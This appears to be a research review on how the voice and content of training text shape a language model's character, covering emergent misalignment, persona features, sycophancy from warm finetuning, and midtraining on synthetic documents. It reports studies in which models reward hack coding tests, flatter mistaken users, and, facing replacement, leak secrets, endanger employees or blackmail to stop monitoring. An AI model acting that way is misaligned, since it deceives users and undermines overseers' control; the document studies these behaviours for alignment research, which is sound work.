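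Misalignment was easy to undo as well. After training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, the researchers trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, and almost all of the misalignment disappeared. This is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the formula. If each example were independent evidence about a single author, 6,000 bad examples should easily outweigh 120 good ones, whatever order they came in. Perhaps the model treats the whole set as the work of one writer, or perhaps recent examples have more influence in this kind of training. Either way, the formula is a better guide to the direction of a change than to its size.

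Nadaf's experiments come closer to separating a speaker from what the speaker says. He had Qwen write a response, then fed the same words back to it with two different introductions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. Since the words were identical, any difference in the model's activations had to come from how the speaker was described. He repeated this in four unrelated subjects, including code and sport, and found that the differences lay in much the same directions each time. He calls the space these directions form a persona subspace, and he found it before doing any harmful training.

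He then trained the model on harmful advice while removing the persona subspace from its activations. None of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 27.7% without this intervention. Removing a random subspace of the same size made almost no difference (27.5%). When he added the persona subspace to the activations of a model not trained on harmful advice, up to 45.4% of its answers became misaligned. Adding a random direction had no such effect.

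This is strong evidence that something in the model both distinguishes reckless speakers from cautious ones and is involved in emergent misalignment. It is less clear what the intervention removed. The model also completely failed to learn the harmful advice it was being trained to give, so Nadaf may have removed its ability to portray any bad character, which would prevent misalignment for a less interesting reason. He acknowledges this and notes that he tested only one model. Removing the subspace after training, when the model was already misaligned, eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

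Nadaf also tested whether his persona subspace merely captured writing style. He used the same method to find the directions that separate different styles, and about 82% of the persona subspace lay outside them. If this also holds for nihilists, a developer who softens the vocabulary of her training essays may leave most of their author's character unchanged. Style still has some effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemma 2 that gave misaligned answers 27.5% of the time after training on bad medical advice. When they strengthened a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty, the rate fell to 1.25%.

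### Villains who don't know they're villains

The simplest version of the hypothesis is that finetuning replaces a helpful character with a nasty but equally lifelike one. Several results suggest that finetuning produces something less coherent.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful finetuning also damages a model's general ability to play characters. They had models answer a questionnaire about morality, on a scale from 0 to 5, in the role of 100 different people. They asked each question ten times per role. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme answers 19% of the time before training on insecure code and 73% of the time afterwards. It also became much more likely to contradict itself when asked the same question again in the same role.

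GPT-4o made no mistakes, before or after training, when asked to look up numbers in a table using the questionnaire's answer format, so these models had not simply become bad at questionnaires. When Costa and Vicente asked the original models to play a toxic character, the models rated care and fairness as unimportant. Most of the models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, still rated both as important, along with nearly everything else on the questionnaire, so they had not simply become villains either.

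Some of the damage came from finetuning in general. Training on secure code raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers to 48%. Across four models, it reduced the consistency of repeated answers by an average of 60%, compared with 75% for insecure code. A developer who trains a model on nihilist essays might therefore get cruder moral advice partly because of the finetuning itself. To find out, she could train another copy on essays about an unrelated subject, such as bridge-building.

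Persona-model collapse would be a particular problem for counter-stereotypical framings, such as a kindly nihilist. A model can portray her only if it can combine nihilism with warmth. If finetuning makes the model's characters coarser, the model may portray a stereotypical nihilist even though the training documents describe a kind one. The developer could then mistake this failure of characterisation for a conclusion the model drew from the argument.

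The character can also vary with the training data in odd ways. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B separately on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model whether it was more like an aligned AI system or a misaligned one. After training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or advice about extreme sports, the models picked the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. After training on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice, they picked the aligned description every time, even though they also gave harmful answers to many questions.

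Weckauff and colleagues also tested whether the model trained on insecure code would identify its own answers. They showed it pairs of answers to the same question, one of which it had given, and asked which it would be more likely to produce. It picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was very harmful. The model could still have taken on a kind of persona, since people can also be hypocrites or deceive themselves. But the result shows that we can't find out whether a model has taken on a nihilist's character by asking it to describe itself.

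Marks and colleagues can accommodate most of this, because they don't claim that the Assistant is a single coherent persona or that persona selection explains everything a model does. But the more combinations of traits their account allows, the less it predicts. To apply it to nihilism, we'd have to say in advance which traits go with nihilism in the model's pretraining text, then check that the model acquires those traits and not others. Otherwise, we could too easily invent a character to fit the results, even if the model became colder, more sarcastic and more concerned with fairness.

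There is also evidence against a general change of character. Costa and Vicente cite work by Mingxuan Li and colleagues, who found that a question's distance from the training data predicts how harmful a model's answer will be. Models prompted to play an evil character show a different pattern. If training had made a model's whole character evil, it should presumably behave more like the prompted models.

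Weckauff and colleagues also took models already trained on harmful advice and trained them further to say either that they were conscious or that they were not. Both kinds of training reduced harmful answers by a similar amount. Since the claims contradict each other, the reduction probably doesn't follow from either one. The researchers suggest that both datasets may have returned the model to its usual role as the Assistant, because both feature an AI system reflecting on its own nature. If so, the speaker the datasets shared mattered more than what it claimed.

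### Villains on the web

Vetter and colleagues ran the experiment most relevant to teaching a belief through documents. Others had found misaligned characters inside models, presumably learned in pretraining. The researchers asked what kind of text had produced these characters and whether the same text could bring them out again.

The researchers began with four open models and found features that caused misalignment when strengthened, including one in Gemma 3 27B that they named "harmful jailbreak persona". They then searched a million web pages to find where these features were most active. Many of the pages they found were about fictional villains, domination and coercion. Others had no common subject but shared a mocking or cynical tone. The companies haven't published their pretraining data, so the researchers couldn't check whether the models had trained on these particular pages,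 but the models had probably trained on many like them.

The researchers then finetuned models on the most misaligned pages. They had one language model write a user's question that each page might answer, and a second clean up leftovers from the web format, with instructions to preserve the page's content, tone and meaning. The finetuning did not reliably produce misalignment. The highest rate was 4.58%, in Gemma 3, and almost a third of that model's answers were incoherent. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that human-written text made models broadly misaligned only if the models had also become slightly incoherent or had already been slightly misaligned.

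The results changed when Vetter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read each page and write a new question and answer based on its content. After training on 1,000 of these pairs, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.42% of the time, and fewer than a tenth of its answers were incoherent. Pairs based on randomly chosen web pages raised the rate to only 3.96%, so the villainous content contributed. Pairs made for one Gemma model also increased misalignment in the other.

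The results don't establish that text has to be in the form of an answer before it can change the Assistant's character. The human-written pages were also in the answer slot, following a question, though they didn't read like answers. The synthetic pairs had the structure of a reply, but a language model had also phrased them. Vetter and colleagues can't say which of these differences mattered, and they suggest testing answers written by people.

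They suggest that finetuning may attach a character the model already knows to the role of the Assistant, rather than teach it a new one, which would explain both results. From a villainous reply to a user, the model would learn that the Assistant is a villain, while a web page about a villain would only add another to the many it knows. In support of this, training on unedited pages strengthened the relevant feature in 21 of 23 cases but didn't reliably make models misbehave, so the models seem to have responded to the character without adopting it.

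This bears on the gap between the author of the nihilist essays and the Assistant. Synthetic documents resemble the web pages in that they aren't replies to anyone, and they resemble the question-and-answer pairs in that a language model wrote them. What we should expect from them therefore depends on whether the reply format or the model authorship was responsible.

If the structure of a reply is what matters, synthetic documents should be a fairly safe way to teach a belief without its typical holder's character. The developer's model would learn nihilism from her essays, and perhaps something about nihilists, but it would have little reason to answer users as a nihilist would. Rewriting the essays in the voice of a hospice nurse would then change very little, because the original voice didn't cause the cold advice. The developer might wrongly conclude that speakers don't matter, even though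 they would matter a great deal if a model were trained on a nihilist's replies to users. This explanation would fit the stronger effects in the experiments on Catholic doctrine and claims of consciousness, both of which used questions and answers.

If a language model's phrasing is what matters, synthetic documents could transmit a character quite well, but it might be the character of the AI system that wrote them rather than that of the supposed author. For example, a model finetuned on essays by a hypothetical nurse might pick up whatever is typical of that AI system. The developer would then have trouble creating an atypical speaker, because the same system would have written the nurse's essays, the sneering sceptic's essays and the control essays.

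Documents may also change a model's character in ways that the low rates of misalignment don't reflect. Vetter and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if another model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment. An answer telling a user that she may as well stop visiting her uncle might not score that low. A model could become noticeably colder from reading nihilists, and this test might miss it.

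## What happens when the content stays the same and the voice changes?

When researchers change only the voice of training text, a model's beliefs and opinions mostly stay the same, but the way it treats users can change a lot. For example, models trained on warmer versions of the same answers are more likely to agree with users who are wrong. None of these experiments used a metaphysical belief, and the rewriting often changed some of the content too, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen if the developer had a kinder author rewrite her nihilist essays.

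### Real experts, invented experts and none

Slocum and colleagues ran the closest thing to a speaker swap with synthetic documents. To test whether a model learns a false fact better from sources that look trustworthy, they asked Anthropic's Claude to revise their finished documents as lightly as possible. One version replaced all the fictional people and institutions with well-known ones. A second used believable fictional ones, a third removed every affiliation and sign of credibility, and a fourth replaced the technical language with everyday words.

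The first three versions worked equally well, so it didn't matter whether a document recommending baking cakes at 450°F cited a real cookery school, an invented one or nobody. The version in everyday words did somewhat worse on some tests, mainly one that presents the model with highly technical descriptions of the world in question. Slocum and colleagues warn that this revision was cruder than the others and often made the documents more generic, so they can't say what caused the drop.

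In a related test, they started with poor documents, full of vague claims and leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and had Claude improve one aspect at a time. Making the documents more realistic helped much less than making them consistent with the false world or stating the claim more directly. The content and clarity of the claims seem to have mattered more than who appeared to be making them.

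But a source's credibility is different from its character. A famous baker and an obscure one can be equally kind, and both would probably describe an oven in the same neutral tone. The test also had no disreputable sources, such as someone with a grudge against cookery schools. Slocum and colleagues measured only whether the model accepted the fact, and a model could learn nihilism equally well from two authors but become colder after reading only one.

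The result is still useful to the developer because it eases the worry that a hospice nurse might teach a model nihilism more effectively than a sneering sceptic would. If credentials affect a model so little, a credible speaker may be a smaller problem than with human readers.

Everyday language could cause more trouble, because a nurse would probably write more plainly than a philosopher. If the plainer essays taught the model nihilism less thoroughly, its advice might stay warm for that reason, and the developer might wrongly credit the nurse's kindness.

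### Learning whom to trust

Models can learn to trust one source more than another. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Some training examples were definitions linking an alias to a name, and others were questions and answers about the person behind the alias. Each definition contained one of two random strings, which acted as a source's name. Definitions from the first source always agreed with the questions and answers, and definitions from the second never did.

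The researchers then trained the model on new definitions from both sources, this time without questions and answers to confirm or contradict them. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition came from the reliable source. The strings had no meaning of their own, so the model must have learned the difference in the first stage.

The effect was small and noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. It weakened when the reliable source was sometimes wrong and the unreliable one sometimes right. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with definitions from a source it had never seen than with those from the reliable source. They couldn't explain this. Training may have lowered the weight the model gives the unreliable source more than it raised the weight it gives the reliable one.

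This is compatible with what Slocum and colleagues found. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model had evidence that one source was unreliable, whereas the documents about cakes all agreed. Any preference for famous institutions would have had to come from pretraining, and the 40,000 documents may have outweighed it.

Pretraining could well teach such preferences. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that knowing the content of a Wikipedia article is more useful for predicting other text than knowing the content of a post on 4chan, an anonymous and often abusive forum. If models have learned this, nihilist essays written like angry forum posts might convince a model less than the same arguments written like journal articles, though they might also make it ruder.

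### Warmer answers and more mistakes

In Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the change of voice has more to do with character. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots, and told GPT-4o to keep all the facts but rewrite the chatbots' 3,667 replies as if the user's closest and most supportive friend had written them. They then finetuned five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

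The warm models were wrong more often than the originals, by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The gap was 11 points when users stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", and 11.9 points when users said they were sad.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the warm models' errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Finetuning in general wasn't the cause. When the researchers trained two of the models on cold versions of the same replies, which were concise and emotionally neutral, the cold models made at most 3 points more errors than the originals and sometimes made considerably fewer.

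The researchers suggest that warmth and honesty may conflict in the human writing that models learn from, as when friends tell white lies, or that people who rate chatbots' answers may reward warmth over accuracy. If the first explanation is right, this is a case of speaker-following. The replies implied a certain kind of person, and the models picked up that person's habit of agreeing with others, even though the replies themselves were supposed to be accurate.

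However, the instructions also asked GPT-4o to reassure users and validate their feelings. A reply that adds "of course you feel that way" has slightly different content from one that doesn't. The models may have learned to validate feelings directly from such replies and then extended the habit to beliefs, since telling someone that her feelings make sense is fairly close to telling her that she is right.

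Warmth towards the user could also hide the problem with the advice about the uncle. A model that sounds like the user's closest friend might tell her that she has been a saint, that she can't pour from an empty cup, and that she should stop visiting him. This is much the same advice the cold model gave, and it is no better for the uncle. The developer would have to measure the model's concern for him separately from its friendliness to his niece.

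### Food safety from a wellness magazine

The most direct comparison of voice and content comes from Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They finetuned GPT-4.1 separately on three sets of answers to the same 100 questions about food safety. The first was accurate and written like a textbook. The second was meant to have the same content in the voice of "a polished wellness publication", with much talk of purity and contamination. The third contained false answers, such as advice to trust one's senses over thermometers.

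The researchers then asked each model about other subjects and had a language model judge score the answers from 0 (rigorously scientific) to 1 (credulous, in the style of wellness culture). As a control, they included 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, which leave little room for credulity. In a separate test, users described 40 dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy, and the judge scored how firmly the model pushed back, with 1 the firmest. In a third test, the researchers asked for the model's opinion of eight topics, such as immigrants or gay marriage, and counted extreme answers.

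| Training answers | Change in credulity: health | Change: science in general | Change: hobbies and skills | Pushback against delusions | Extreme opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | – | – | – | 0.74 | 0% |
| Accurate, textbook voice | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.27 | 0.82 | 0% |
| Accurate, wellness voice | +0.49 | +0.21 | +0.27 | 0.58 | 0% |
| False | +0.88 | +0.90 | +0.59 | 0.10 | 69% |

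The judge seems to have been partly scoring tone. Training on textbook answers about food lowered the credulity score on hobbies by 0.27, presumably because the model started to write about hobbies more drily, since they leave little room for credulity. On questions about health, the wellness voice appeared to do more than half as much damage as outright falsehood, but some of that apparent damage may also reflect tone.

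If we treat the change on hobbies (0.27) as a rough measure of tone, the wellness voice raised credulity about health by only 0.22 (0.49 − 0.27). It didn't raise credulity about science in general, where the change was 0.21, less than on hobbies. False answers raised credulity about science by 0.90, which is far too much for tone to explain. These subtractions are crude because the original model's answers about hobbies scored higher than its answers about health, and because the wellness model may really have given some credulous advice about hobbies.

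The test with delusions is less vulnerable to this problem because it measures how the model responds to a user's mistake. When a user blamed a 5G tower for intrusive thoughts, the original model firmly corrected him, but the wellness model told him it was understandable that he wanted to take decisive action. Pushback fell by 0.72 between the textbook answers and the false ones. The change of voice accounts for 0.24 of this, or a third, and the change from accurate to false answers accounts for the rest.

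We shouldn't make too much of that third. Pushback also fell to 0.51 in a model that Graham and colleagues trained on right-leaning but professional business and finance advice, unrelated to wellness. With only 40 prompts, some of the variation between models may be noise. Still, another of their models, trained on marketing copy for food supplements, scored 0.59. The claims in that copy all had some research behind them, though they were chosen to sell a product. Together with Ibrahim and colleagues' results, this makes it fairly plausible that a soothing or enthusiastic voice makes a model less likely to contradict people.

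The researchers didn't completely separate voice from content. One of the textbook answers explains how temperature affects bacterial growth and mentions that *Listeria* can keep multiplying in a refrigerator. The wellness version leaves out *Listeria* and most of the chemistry, and adds a narrator who puts her groceries straight into the refrigerator and composts anything left out for over two hours. Training a model on a hundred such answers therefore exposes it to less science as well as a different kind of speaker.

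The false answers also changed the voice. Their narrator distrusts experts and complains that modern life has made people "overly fearful of natural processes". The model trained on them volunteered extreme opinions in 69% of its answers. Either the false claims or the personality of someone who makes them could have caused this. Personality seems the better explanation, since claims about refrigeration don't imply anything about immigrants. But the wellness voice alone produced no extreme opinions in the same test.

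Training also affected the model more than a few examples in a prompt did. When Graham and colleagues put five of the wellness answers in a prompt and told the original GPT-4.1 to continue in the same style and with the same values, its credulity about health rose by 0.14 and its score on hobbies by 0.19. The prompt changed little besides the tone. A developer who tested a few essays in a prompt before training on them could underestimate the effect of training.

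### The same economics in two tones

Graham and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. A right-leaning answer about what to tax might stress the damage that taxes on capital do, while a left-leaning one might stress that the rich own most of the capital. The original answers were in dry academic prose. The researchers then had them rewritten in a chatbot's usual friendly tone, with the same structure and content.

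The researchers measured the effect on other subjects in three ways. First, a language model judged the politics of the trained models' answers on ten topics, such as criminal justice and education. A negative change means a shift to the right, and the averages over the ten topics are calculated from the published figures for each topic. Second, the trained models chose between a right-leaning and a left-leaning option in 159 questions, which needed no judge. Third, the models answered 1,506 questions from American opinion surveys, and the researchers compared their answers with those of Democrats and Republicans. A higher score on this comparison means closer to Democrats, and the original GPT-4.1 scored 0.047.

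| Politics of the training answers | Tone | Average judged change | Left-leaning choices | Closeness to Democrats | Extreme opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Academic | −0.20 | 23% | 0.008 | 28% |
| Right | Chatbot | −0.13 | 27% | −0.002 | 2% |
| Left | Academic | +0.19 | 84% | 0.072 | 1% |
| Left | Chatbot | +0.16 | 83% | 0.073 | 0% |

According to the judge, the friendlier tone weakened the shift, especially for right-leaning answers. But the tone made almost no difference when the models had to pick an option. The content of the training data seems to have determined which opinions the models held, while the tone affected how partisan they sounded when they wrote freely.

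Tone made the largest difference in the last column. When asked an open question such as what it thought of Jewish people, the model trained on right-leaning academic prose often volunteered extreme remarks, and the model trained on the chatbot version rarely did. One explanation is that dry academic prose is unlike the Assistant's normal voice, so training on it moved the model further from the character that usually avoids such remarks. But the two models scored almost the same (0.28 and 0.29 out of 1) on leading questions meant to draw out extreme right-wing views. So the chatbot tone may have made the model more tactful without changing what it would say if pressed.

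The researchers also tested the voice without the content by telling the original GPT-4.1, in a prompt, that it was an economist who emphasised market efficiency. It readily adopted the dry prose, but on other subjects it mostly wrote what an academic economist might write, and showed less of the ideology that the training answers conveyed.

A similar split could easily occur with nihilism. Suppose the developer rewrites her essays in a gentler voice and the model's replies about the uncle become gentler too. If she asks the model to choose between "keep visiting" and "stop visiting", it might still choose "stop visiting" as often as before, which would mean that only its tone had changed.

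### A music professor and some sports fans

If a model takes on a speaker's character, its opinions on different subjects should fit a recognisable person, who may not be consistently left-wing or right-wing. Graham and colleagues trained one model that looks a bit like this. Its training data was 150 answers about music, with no political content, from a snobbish lover of the classics who believes that good taste is real and takes years of disciplined listening to acquire.

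The model moved right on relationships (−0.19) and cultural taste (−0.08), and left on politics outside the West (+0.10) and the environment (+0.08). It also gave extreme answers to a fifth of the questions about transgender people. The researchers attribute these mixed results to the character in the training data, since a snobbish professor of music has no obvious place on the political spectrum. In their discussion, they say the model leaned left on relationships, but their figures show the opposite.

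Nobody predicted this combination of conservatism and concern for the environment. It's easy to imagine someone in a university music department who fits it, but we could probably have imagined someone to fit almost any other combination. When the researchers put five of the professor's answers in a prompt for the original GPT-4.1, its opinions moved slightly to the left overall, so the politics the model first associated with the professor don't match those it learned from training on his answers.

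The professor's manner doesn't seem to have caused the mixture either. The researchers trained another copy of the model on the same opinions about music in a chatbot's tone, and it showed nearly the same pattern, including the rightward shift on relationships (−0.17) and the leftward shift on politics outside the West (+0.11). If the model inferred a character, it did so from the professor's views on music rather than from how he expressed them.

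The effect was clearer when the speaker fit a clearer stereotype. Another set of 100 short answers came from a conservative, working-class American who prefers country music to hip-hop. After training on them, the model moved right on all ten topics, by 0.30 on criminal justice and 0.31 on the environment, and gave extreme answers to half of the open questions. Liking country music gives no reason to support longer prison sentences, so this is good evidence that a model can acquire a person's politics from his tastes.

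Such stereotypes don't always appear when we expect them. In Terry (2026), *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, the training data was a single question, "What's your favorite sports team?", with about a hundred different answers. One copy of Qwen2.5-32B learned to name teams from the American South, and another learned to name teams from coastal states. Terry predicted that the Southern copy would become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal, then asked both copies nine political questions, each to be answered with a number from 0 to 9.

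Both copies' opinions changed in much the same way. They became more supportive of the right to bear arms, usually a conservative position, and of abortion, usually a liberal one. The original model had given gay marriage a 9 almost every time, and both copies now occasionally gave it a 1. If Terry had trained only the Southern copy, he might have taken this as confirmation of the stereotype.

When Terry asked the models to explain their most surprising answers, some defended them and others took them back ("My response should have been a 9"). The coastal copy explained an answer about abortion with "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". He suggests that the training may have made the models less coherent, or may have taught them to express opinions, since the original model tended to say it had none.

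This isn't strong evidence against speaker-following. You can tell very little about a fan's politics from their team, because a city's liberals and conservatives often support the same one. Country music is a stronger hint, and the answers about it also included remarks about filthy lyrics and real instruments. The two experiments used different models and methods, so we can't be sure that the strength of the hint explains the difference in results. But Terry's result shows that a developer can't assume she knows which traits a model will associate with a speaker.

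### Content also reveals a speaker

In these experiments, voice mainly affected how readily a model contradicted users and what it volunteered, while content mainly affected which facts and opinions it accepted. Content can change a model's views without giving it any reason to change them. The right-leaning economics answers moved the model to the right on both capital taxation and criminal justice, although a view on the first doesn't imply a view on the second. The results therefore don't show that models follow arguments and take only their manner from speakers.

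Some of this may not depend on an imagined speaker. Graham and colleagues asked their models questions such as whether to turn left or right at a fork in the road. The original model chose right 44.5% of the time, the model trained on right-leaning academic answers 49.0%, and the one trained on left-leaning academic answers 36.1%. Conservatives aren't generally more likely to turn right at forks, so the models were probably following an association between words.

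Changing a text's voice therefore removes only some of the clues about its speaker, because the claims themselves are also clues to who would make them. A model could attribute the nurse's gentleness to good manners and still associate nihilists with the same traits as before.

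## Can training documents give a belief new associations?

Training documents can give a belief new associations, at least if the model didn't already have strong ones. Replacing an old association seems to be much harder, and in one careful attempt the documents may have strengthened it. Counter-stereotypical pairings depend on replacing old associations. The hospice nurse's essays reason from nihilism to kindness, but a model that stays cold after training on them may still associate nihilists with coldness. Nobody appears to have tested this with nihilism or determinism, so the evidence comes from experiments on cheese, cheating and politics.

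### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

Li and colleagues call their method *model spec midtraining*. After pretraining, but before a model learns to answer users, they train it on synthetic documents about its spec, the developer's description of how it should behave. They then train it on example conversations in which an assistant follows the spec. The documents give reasons for the behaviour, which the examples alone often don't make clear.

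An assistant that says it prefers cream cheese to Brie, and has other tastes of that kind, might like things that are cheap and easy to find, might like American things, or might just like cream cheese. Li and colleagues wrote one spec that explained the assistant's tastes by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability documents then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the copy trained on the pro-American documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

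Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed these values less. The documents therefore seem to have linked the tastes to a value, so that training on the tastes also taught the value. Another possible explanation is that the documents taught the value directly, and the cheese conversations only taught the model to express preferences.

If nihilism worked like cheese preferences, a developer could first train a model on documents in which nihilists are kind because nothing forbids it, then train it to assert nihilism, and the model would become kind too. But cheese is an easy case, because pretraining text probably contains little about the politics of people who like cream cheese.

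### Impermanence in the office

Li and colleagues also tried their method on a more serious problem. In their tests, a model runs a company's email, learns from the messages that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company secrets or putting an employee in danger.

The spec for this experiment explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. It also uses Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage the model to be calm about the parts of its existence that won't last. After training on documents about the spec and on simple example conversations, Qwen2.5-32B chose harmful actions 5% of the time, down from 68%, and Qwen3-32B did so 7% of the time, down from 54%. Training on conversations that included the assistant's written reasoning, without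 the documents, resulted in rates of 48% and 14%, respectively.

This is about as close as the experiments come to improving a model's conduct by teaching it metaphysics. But these figures compare the whole spec with no spec, and most of the spec isn't metaphysical. Its warnings about fear and about ends and means apply directly to the choice in the test, whether or not things are impermanent. The spec also explicitly encourages calm, so the model didn't need to infer it from impermanence. The example conversations also showed an assistant behaving well.

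Even if the Buddhist material did help, we wouldn't know how. A model might reason that there is little point in protecting something that can't last, although that argument would also apply to the employee, who is impermanent too. It might also have learned that people who talk about impermanence tend to be gentle and unhurried, and started to behave like them.

Another of Li and colleagues' experiments gives some evidence that reasons matter. They wrote three specs containing the same five rules. The first had only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many narrower rules and was as long as the second. Both longer specs reduced harmful behaviour, so some of the benefit comes from added detail. But explanations did more to prevent reasoning in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate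 of such reasoning was 20% with the bare rules, 12% with the narrower rules and 2% with the explanations. In Qwen3-32B, it was 6%, 2% and 0%.

This is some evidence that models follow arguments in documents. However, someone who explains her rules also seems more thoughtful than someone who only lists them, so the explanations may have conveyed a thoughtful character as well.

### Praising the cheats

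*Shallow Beliefs*, by Arun Jose and Julian Stastny, examines whether documents can replace an association the model already has. Models that learn to reward hack, for example by tricking the tests for a coding problem, often become misaligned more broadly, perhaps because pretraining taught them to associate such cheating with bad character. Jose and Stastny tried to break this association in advance.

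Jose and Stastny's roughly 56,000 documents, about 200 million tokens (pieces of text), describe a world where AI systems that exploit loopholes help developers find and fix those loopholes. One is an article from an imaginary 2035 issue of *Scientific American*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. An honest solution would fail, but a model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into its code. For comparison, they gave the same reinforcement learning to copies of Llama that had not been trained on the documents.

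Before the coding stage, the documents seemed to have worked. The model described reward hacking favorably, assumed in related tasks that hacking was good, and defended this view when challenged more than the original model did. It also judged cheating answers more favorably when Jose and Stastny presented them as its own.

The model trained on the documents still became misaligned when it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny scored each model from 0 to 1 by averaging ten measures. Eight were ratings of the model's conversations with an automated auditor. The other two came from scenarios in which the model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system, or frame a colleague for breaking the law. The five models that learned to cheat without training on the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36, while the four trained on them scored between 0.37 and 0.55. If the documents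 had made no difference, a separation this clean would be very unlikely (p = 0.008).

Some of the gap was there before any model had cheated. The documents alone raised the rate of misbehaviour in the blackmail scenario from about 0 to about 0.9, and Jose and Stastny aren't sure why. They therefore recalculated the scores without that scenario.

| Training documents | Before learning to cheat | After learning to cheat | Change |
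|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 0.298 | +0.033 |
| Favourable to reward hacking | 0.298 | 0.432 | +0.134 |

Learning to cheat raised the score four times as much in the model that had read that cheating was good. Coding practice alone doesn't explain this, because when Jose and Stastny made cheating on the tests impossible, that model's score reached only 0.334 after the same kind of training.

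The idea in the documents could prevent misalignment when given as an inoculation prompt. Jose and Stastny told models during the coding stage that cheating was acceptable this time, and the models cheated without becoming broadly misaligned. Reading the idea in documents beforehand wasn't enough to prevent this.

A further experiment showed that documents could create a new association. Jose and Stastny generated about 19,000 documents, including a science museum label, claiming that reward-hacking AI systems tend to be consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes. Learning to cheat didn't normally make Llama more consequentialist, and the documents alone had little effect. But a model trained on the documents before learning to cheat gave consequentialist reasons much more often on a range of moral questions. This took a third as many documents as the failed attempt to override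 an existing association.

The two experiments differ in what they measured as well as in whether the association was new. One measured misconduct and the other moral reasoning, which may be easier to shift. Consequentialism is also a natural belief for a cheat, so the documents may have strengthened a faint association rather than created a new one. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that their distinction is a simplification, because "reward hacking is helpful" is itself a new association. They tested only one model and one set of coding problems, and they think more or better documents might have worked.

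### Why the documents may have backfired

Jose and Stastny suggest that their documents strengthened the link between reward hacking and misalignment. This could have happened because documents arguing against a stereotype tend to mention it. The imaginary *Scientific American* article opens with an AI system that drove a boat in circles to collect points, and says this felt like a warning. It soon says that loophole-hunting turned out to be valuable, but then describes cases such as hospital managers who manipulated waiting times and teachers who altered their pupils' test answers. Training on thousands of such articles repeatedly exposes a model to loophole-hunting alongside examples of dishonesty.

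Google DeepMind researchers had a similar problem when they wrote documents describing the good traits of the company's Gemini model. In many of their early documents, a character criticised something Gemini had done and then realised that Gemini had been right. The researchers suspect that this made the documents' message unclear to the model.

The passage about the invented nurse has the same fault. It begins with her sister's assumption that a nihilist would be watching the clock, so a model trained on it would encounter the stereotype before the exception. In a better version, the nurse would deny that anything is morally wrong, fetch the chair and sit down, without mentioning what anyone expected of her. If the developer argues too hard in her essays that nihilists can be kind, the essays could make her model's advice about the uncle colder.

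### Far from the documents

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a larger test of whether associations from documents last. The researchers started with three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained one on 230,000 documents, such as mock news features and film plots, in which AI systems choose to behave well. They trained another on documents in which AI systems choose to behave badly, and the third on neither set. All three then received the same further training in mathematics, coding and related reasoning, with no safety training.

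On multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In ordinary conversation, the copies that had read about good and bad AI systems scored about the same on all but two tests, and the differences on those two were in opposite directions. On tasks where the models had to act, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

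Training on documents about badly behaved AI systems even seemed to help a little. On the conversational tests, both copies trained on documents did at least as well as the copy trained on none. The OpenAI researchers suggest that the documents made alignment a more prominent subject, however the characters in them behaved. If nihilist essays have the same effect, they might make a model talk more about duty in general, which is a third explanation for a change in its advice.

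OpenAI's result seems to conflict with Li and colleagues', but the two experiments used different training after the documents. Li and colleagues used conversations that demonstrated the intended behaviour, and the association may have influenced what the model learned from them. OpenAI trained its copies on mathematics and code, which were unrelated to the characters in the documents. The experiments don't clearly differ in whether they gave reasons, because OpenAI's documents also explained why an AI system had made its choice.

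Google DeepMind adapted Li and colleagues' method to Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers trained the model on invented Reddit threads, emails and blog posts about Gemini's good traits, and on conversations showing those traits. They then tested it in four settings unlike the training conversations, including one where it acted as a therapist to a client with escalating delusions. Training on the conversations improved the model's behaviour in all four settings. Training on the documents helped in most of them, often adding to the effect of the conversations.

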